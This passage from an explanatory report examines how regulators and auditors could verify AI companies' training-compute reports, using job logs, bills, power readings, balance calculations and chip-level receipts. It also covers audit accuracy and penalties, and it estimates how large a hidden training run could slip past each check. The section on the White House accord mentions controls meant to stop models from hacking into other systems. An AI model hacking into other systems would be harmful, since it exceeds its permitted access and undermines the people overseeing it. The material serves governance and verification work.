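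The timetable is another weakness. The limit on research would take effect in April 2027, but companies would not need to have their reports independently verified until October 2028. For those 18 months, the state would enforce the limit using figures that the companies had calculated by their own methods and nobody else had checked. Lifland and colleagues add that the regulator would have no power to audit companies itself during that time.

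## How reported figures can be checked

An auditor could start checking compute reports now, using four kinds of record that companies already have. Job logs contain the most detail, but the company writes them itself. Cloud bills and records of chip purchases and electricity use involve outside suppliers, so an auditor can use them to test whether the logs are complete.

| Record | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
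|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long | That no job is missing, or that the descriptions are true |
| Cloud bills | How many chip-hours the company rented from one provider | What the chips did, or what the company rented elsewhere |
| Chip purchases | The most that the company's own chips could have done | How busy the chips were, or whether the company also rents |
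| Electricity use | Roughly how hard a known data centre worked | Whether the work was training or serving customers |

Suppose a company's logs list 9.5 million GPU-hours on rented H100s for one month, but its bills cover 10 million. The company may have reserved chips that it didn't use, since providers charge for those too, or it may have run jobs that were never logged. At 40% utilisation, H100s could perform about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in the missing 500,000 hours. That is enough to train a small general-purpose model, but it is about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so an auditor interested in very large models could reasonably accept the gap.

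Electricity use is a cruder check. A site with 20,000 H100s needs 14 megawatts to run the chips at their maximum rated power, and perhaps two or three times that in total with the rest of the servers and the cooling. If the site draws 60 megawatts, it almost certainly contains equipment the company has not listed. An auditor who finds it drawing 30 megawatts can conclude only that the declared chips were probably busy.

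The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount and the allocation of compute as things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. The amount is much easier to verify because bills and purchase records can largely establish how many chips a company has. An auditor still has to rely on the logs to find out how the company divided those chips between research and customers.

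People can also provide evidence, since an engineer may know about a training run that does not appear in any log. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because other fields have long used them.

### The balance method

Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to limit how much work a data centre could be hiding. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and an inspector verifies the entries. The data centre then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run:

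Remainder = total capacity − verified use

The inspector does not need to know what happened in the remaining hours if there are few enough of them. Scher and Thiergart had in mind treaties between countries, such as the United States and China, but a regulator could use the same calculation for a company.

Take a cluster of 20,000 H100s over 90 days. Its capacity is 20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours.

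| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 43.2 million |
| Verified pretraining run | 22.0 million |
| Verified customer service | 11.0 million |
| Verified experiments | 4.0 million |
| **Remainder** | **6.2 million** |

The company says 3.0 million of the remaining hours, about 7% of capacity, were idle time. If the inspector accepts this, the remainder falls to 3.2 million hours. The next table shows the largest hidden run that would fit into each remainder, using two combinations of speed and utilisation from the earlier examples.

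| What the inspector accepts | Remainder | 16-bit at 40% utilisation | 8-bit at 44% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified jobs only | 6.2 million hours | 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Verified jobs and idle time | 3.2 million hours | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the result depends on both the idle time and the number format. A careful inspector would assume the faster format, and even if the inspector accepted all the idle time, this cluster would still barely reach the limit. Power readings can help confirm the idle time, because a chip that is off or waiting for work uses much less electricity than one training a model.

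Recomputation, which repeats operations during training to save memory, also makes the result less precise. Suppose the company reports 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for its pretraining run, leaving out recomputation as the EU's rules do. Over 22 million H100 hours, that is 31% utilisation. An inspector who expected 41%, the level Meta reported for much of its Llama 3.1 run, would calculate that the run needed only 16.4 million hours.

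Full recomputation gives the chips a third more work, which would account for the other 5.6 million hours. But an undeclared second job that took a quarter of the chips' time would produce the same figures. If the inspector added these 5.6 million hours to the original remainder, the total would be 11.8 million hours, enough for a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP even in 16-bit arithmetic.

The inspector could settle the question by re-running part of the declared job and comparing the results and the time taken. Re-running a thousandth of this pretraining run would take only 22,000 chip-hours, or just over an hour on the whole cluster, but the inspector would need the company's code and data. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they admit is a lot to ask of rival countries.

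One proposal would let an inspector check a company's claim that its chips are serving customers, without seeing any code. The inspector could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run, so the inspector could rule out that the chips were taking part in one.

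Inspectors also have to add up the remainders over time and across sites. In the example, one quarter's remainder of 3.2 million hours is too small for a 16-bit run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs about 7 million, but three such quarters would be enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at training one model across several data centres, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones.

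These checks do not cover chips the inspector does not know about. Scher and Thiergart would look for these by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They could also verify roughly where new chips are by measuring how quickly the chips respond to servers in known places, though this would require better protection against tampering.

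### Estimating operations from outside

Power readings may show more than whether a chip is busy. In an experiment posted on LessWrong in 2026, an outside checker estimated training compute without seeing the developer's code. The test used two linked Nvidia V100s, a chip model from 2017. The checker could see how much power the chips drew, how active their memory was and how much data passed between them.

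The experimenter ran 88 training configurations that differed in features such as model size and text length. The experimenter calibrated the estimator on two thirds of them and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. A simple formula using all three signals had a median error of 15.1% on the test configurations. Using power alone gave a slightly lower error of 12.9%, and a small neural network reduced it to 10.4%. The error grows when a developer tries to under-report.

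For an honest developer, an error of 10.4% is well inside the 30% margin that the European Commission allows, so a regulator could use the estimate to catch large mistakes. But the test models were small and trained on random tokens, one job at a time. The estimator might be considerably less accurate on a cluster of thousands of chips, where many jobs run at once and machines often fail. It would also need a new calibration for every type of chip.

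Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to tell from a chip's power use what kind of work it is doing when a well-funded government is trying to hide that work, although temporary access to the code would help. Company auditors have an easier task because they can ask for that access.

### Receipts from the chips

AI chips could also keep their own records. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in *Part II* of a report series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would have a small extra processor that monitors its work, inside an enclosure that shows if anyone has tampered with it. The design would be open to inspection, so that developers could check it for hidden surveillance and regulators for loopholes.

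To count FLOP, each chip would issue a signed receipt for the operations behind an intermediate result. Only that chip's extra processor could produce the signature, so the company could not invent or alter receipts later. A checker would calculate a finished model's training compute by following the receipts back from its final parameters to the start of training and adding up the operations.

Suppose one chip performs 4 units of work and sends the result to two others, which each perform 3 more units before their results go into the final model. The total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Adding up all the work behind each of the last two results would count the first chip's 4 units twice and give 14. The checker therefore has to identify each receipt and count it only once.

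Receipts would leave open which work belongs in the count. A discarded branch would produce receipts, but none would lead to the final model, so this method would exclude the branch, as the Frontier Model Forum does. To include a teacher model, a regulator would also have to follow the receipts through the teacher's outputs. Receipts for one model also don't show what other chips were doing, so a regulator looking for undeclared runs would still need a balance of the whole cluster's compute.

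Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding such a system.

| Method | What it requires | Progress and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the computers that manage the AI chips, protected by existing security features | Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing products in 2025; security depends on the existing hardware |
| Firmware, the built-in code that controls a chip | An update signed by the manufacturer | Proposed; someone with physical access may be able to bypass it |
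| Parts added to existing chips | An extra processor, or a replacement network card, with a protective enclosure | A prototype measures power; the version that counts operations is a design |
| Parts built into new chips | Several years of work by chip makers | Proposed; probably the most secure |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding built-in parts to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. The new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier development. If manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the replacement would be complete between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so they favour parts that fit existing chips. Their rough guess is that developers would normally accept a 1–2% increase in cost, or 5% if regulations required it.

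Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version of such add-on hardware could be designed and tested in less than two years. Progress seems to have been slower. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey from 1 December by a non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

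*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using devices on the network cables to record the data passing between servers. A secure computer would re-run samples of the work to check whether the records match, and physical monitoring would protect the equipment. This system is also only a design, but it could be quicker to build because it would not require new AI chips.

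### How accurate a company audit could be

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their proposal for company-wide reports is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a strict limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error near 6% despite this incentive.

The 6% depends on those extra measures working as intended, and apparently no AI company has tried them. It is a design estimate, so it deserves less confidence than the 10.4% from the two-chip experiment, even though that experiment was tiny. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies leaving compute out of their own records and mislabeling capabilities research, and they want each report to state that the company has done neither. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie, if staff under pressure keep choosing the more convenient interpretation.

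If the 6% error is a share of all the company's compute, the audit would be accurate enough for the limit they propose. A company that reported 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, still far below the 66% in their example of full-speed development. But in a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the audit could not rule out a hidden training run above California's threshold.

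### What the White House accord asks auditors to examine

Outside auditors will soon be working at the largest AI companies, but they probably won't check compute figures. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Desai (2026) explains in *Schellman CEO* that the auditors will assess whether each company's internal safety controls work. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that these controls are supposed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment and prevent models from hacking into other systems. The commitments Duball describes do not include compute figures.

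The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for finishing the audits. The government has not announced any way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

Desai mainly objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also argues for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors who do less. Both articles come from people in the auditing business, who would benefit from such rules, but the rules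 are in fact missing.

The same gap would weaken a compute audit. A firm that had designed a company's logging system could hardly give an independent opinion on the logs it produces. An audit might also cover the chips a company owns but not the ones it rents. A reader who saw only the favourable conclusion would not know this. Desai wants reports to state what the auditor did and did not examine. For compute, that means listing at least the data centres, cloud accounts and dates covered.

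Companies could add compute to these audits fairly easily, because a job log is an internal control. The auditor would test whether every job creates an entry and compare the totals with bills, which is familiar work for financial auditors. The audit team would also need someone who understands AI research to decide whether an experiment improves capabilities.

### Access, secrecy and penalties

A thorough auditor needs to see nearly everything a company would like to keep secret, including its code, data and plans for the next model. Cloud providers already have some of this access, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that these providers could act as trusted intermediaries under domestic regulation. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have conflicts of interest, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and all three develop their own models. Petrie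 and Aarne also doubt that countries making an agreement with each other could find an intermediary they all trust.

The system of network devices described above is meant to reduce this problem. The two sides would agree in advance on the form of the answer, and the secure computer would release only that answer. A regulator might learn that a run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP without learning the model's size or seeing any of its training data. Until such a system exists, companies have to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect this information, and the public has to trust the auditor's findings.

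Penalties matter because even a good audit will miss some things. Dean and Larsen expect that if a false report could bring real liability, chief executives and boards would order internal checks before signing it. They see three remaining dangers: executives who lie anyway, staff who bend the definitions, and employees who hide work from leadership.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is a weak penalty for large AI companies. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own safety framework, so a false compute figure might violate it only if the company had tied the figure to one of those. The EU's fines for misleading answers are a stronger deterrent because the maximum rises with a company's turnover.

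Financial reports carry the most personal risk for executives. In the United States, investors can sue a listed company over false statements that matter to its value, and executives who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison. Compute figures would fit reasonably well in these reports, since chips are now one of an AI company's largest costs. But securities law protects investors, and a company could argue that investors don't care whether an experiment counted as safety research.

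Enforcing any penalty also requires a counting rule. The invented project described earlier used either 7 × 10^25 or 19 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on whose rules the company followed, so it would be hard to prove that a company lied if it reported the lower figure without naming its rules. SB 53 also excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but without a stated method, a prosecutor would struggle to show that a low figure was deliberate or unreasonable.
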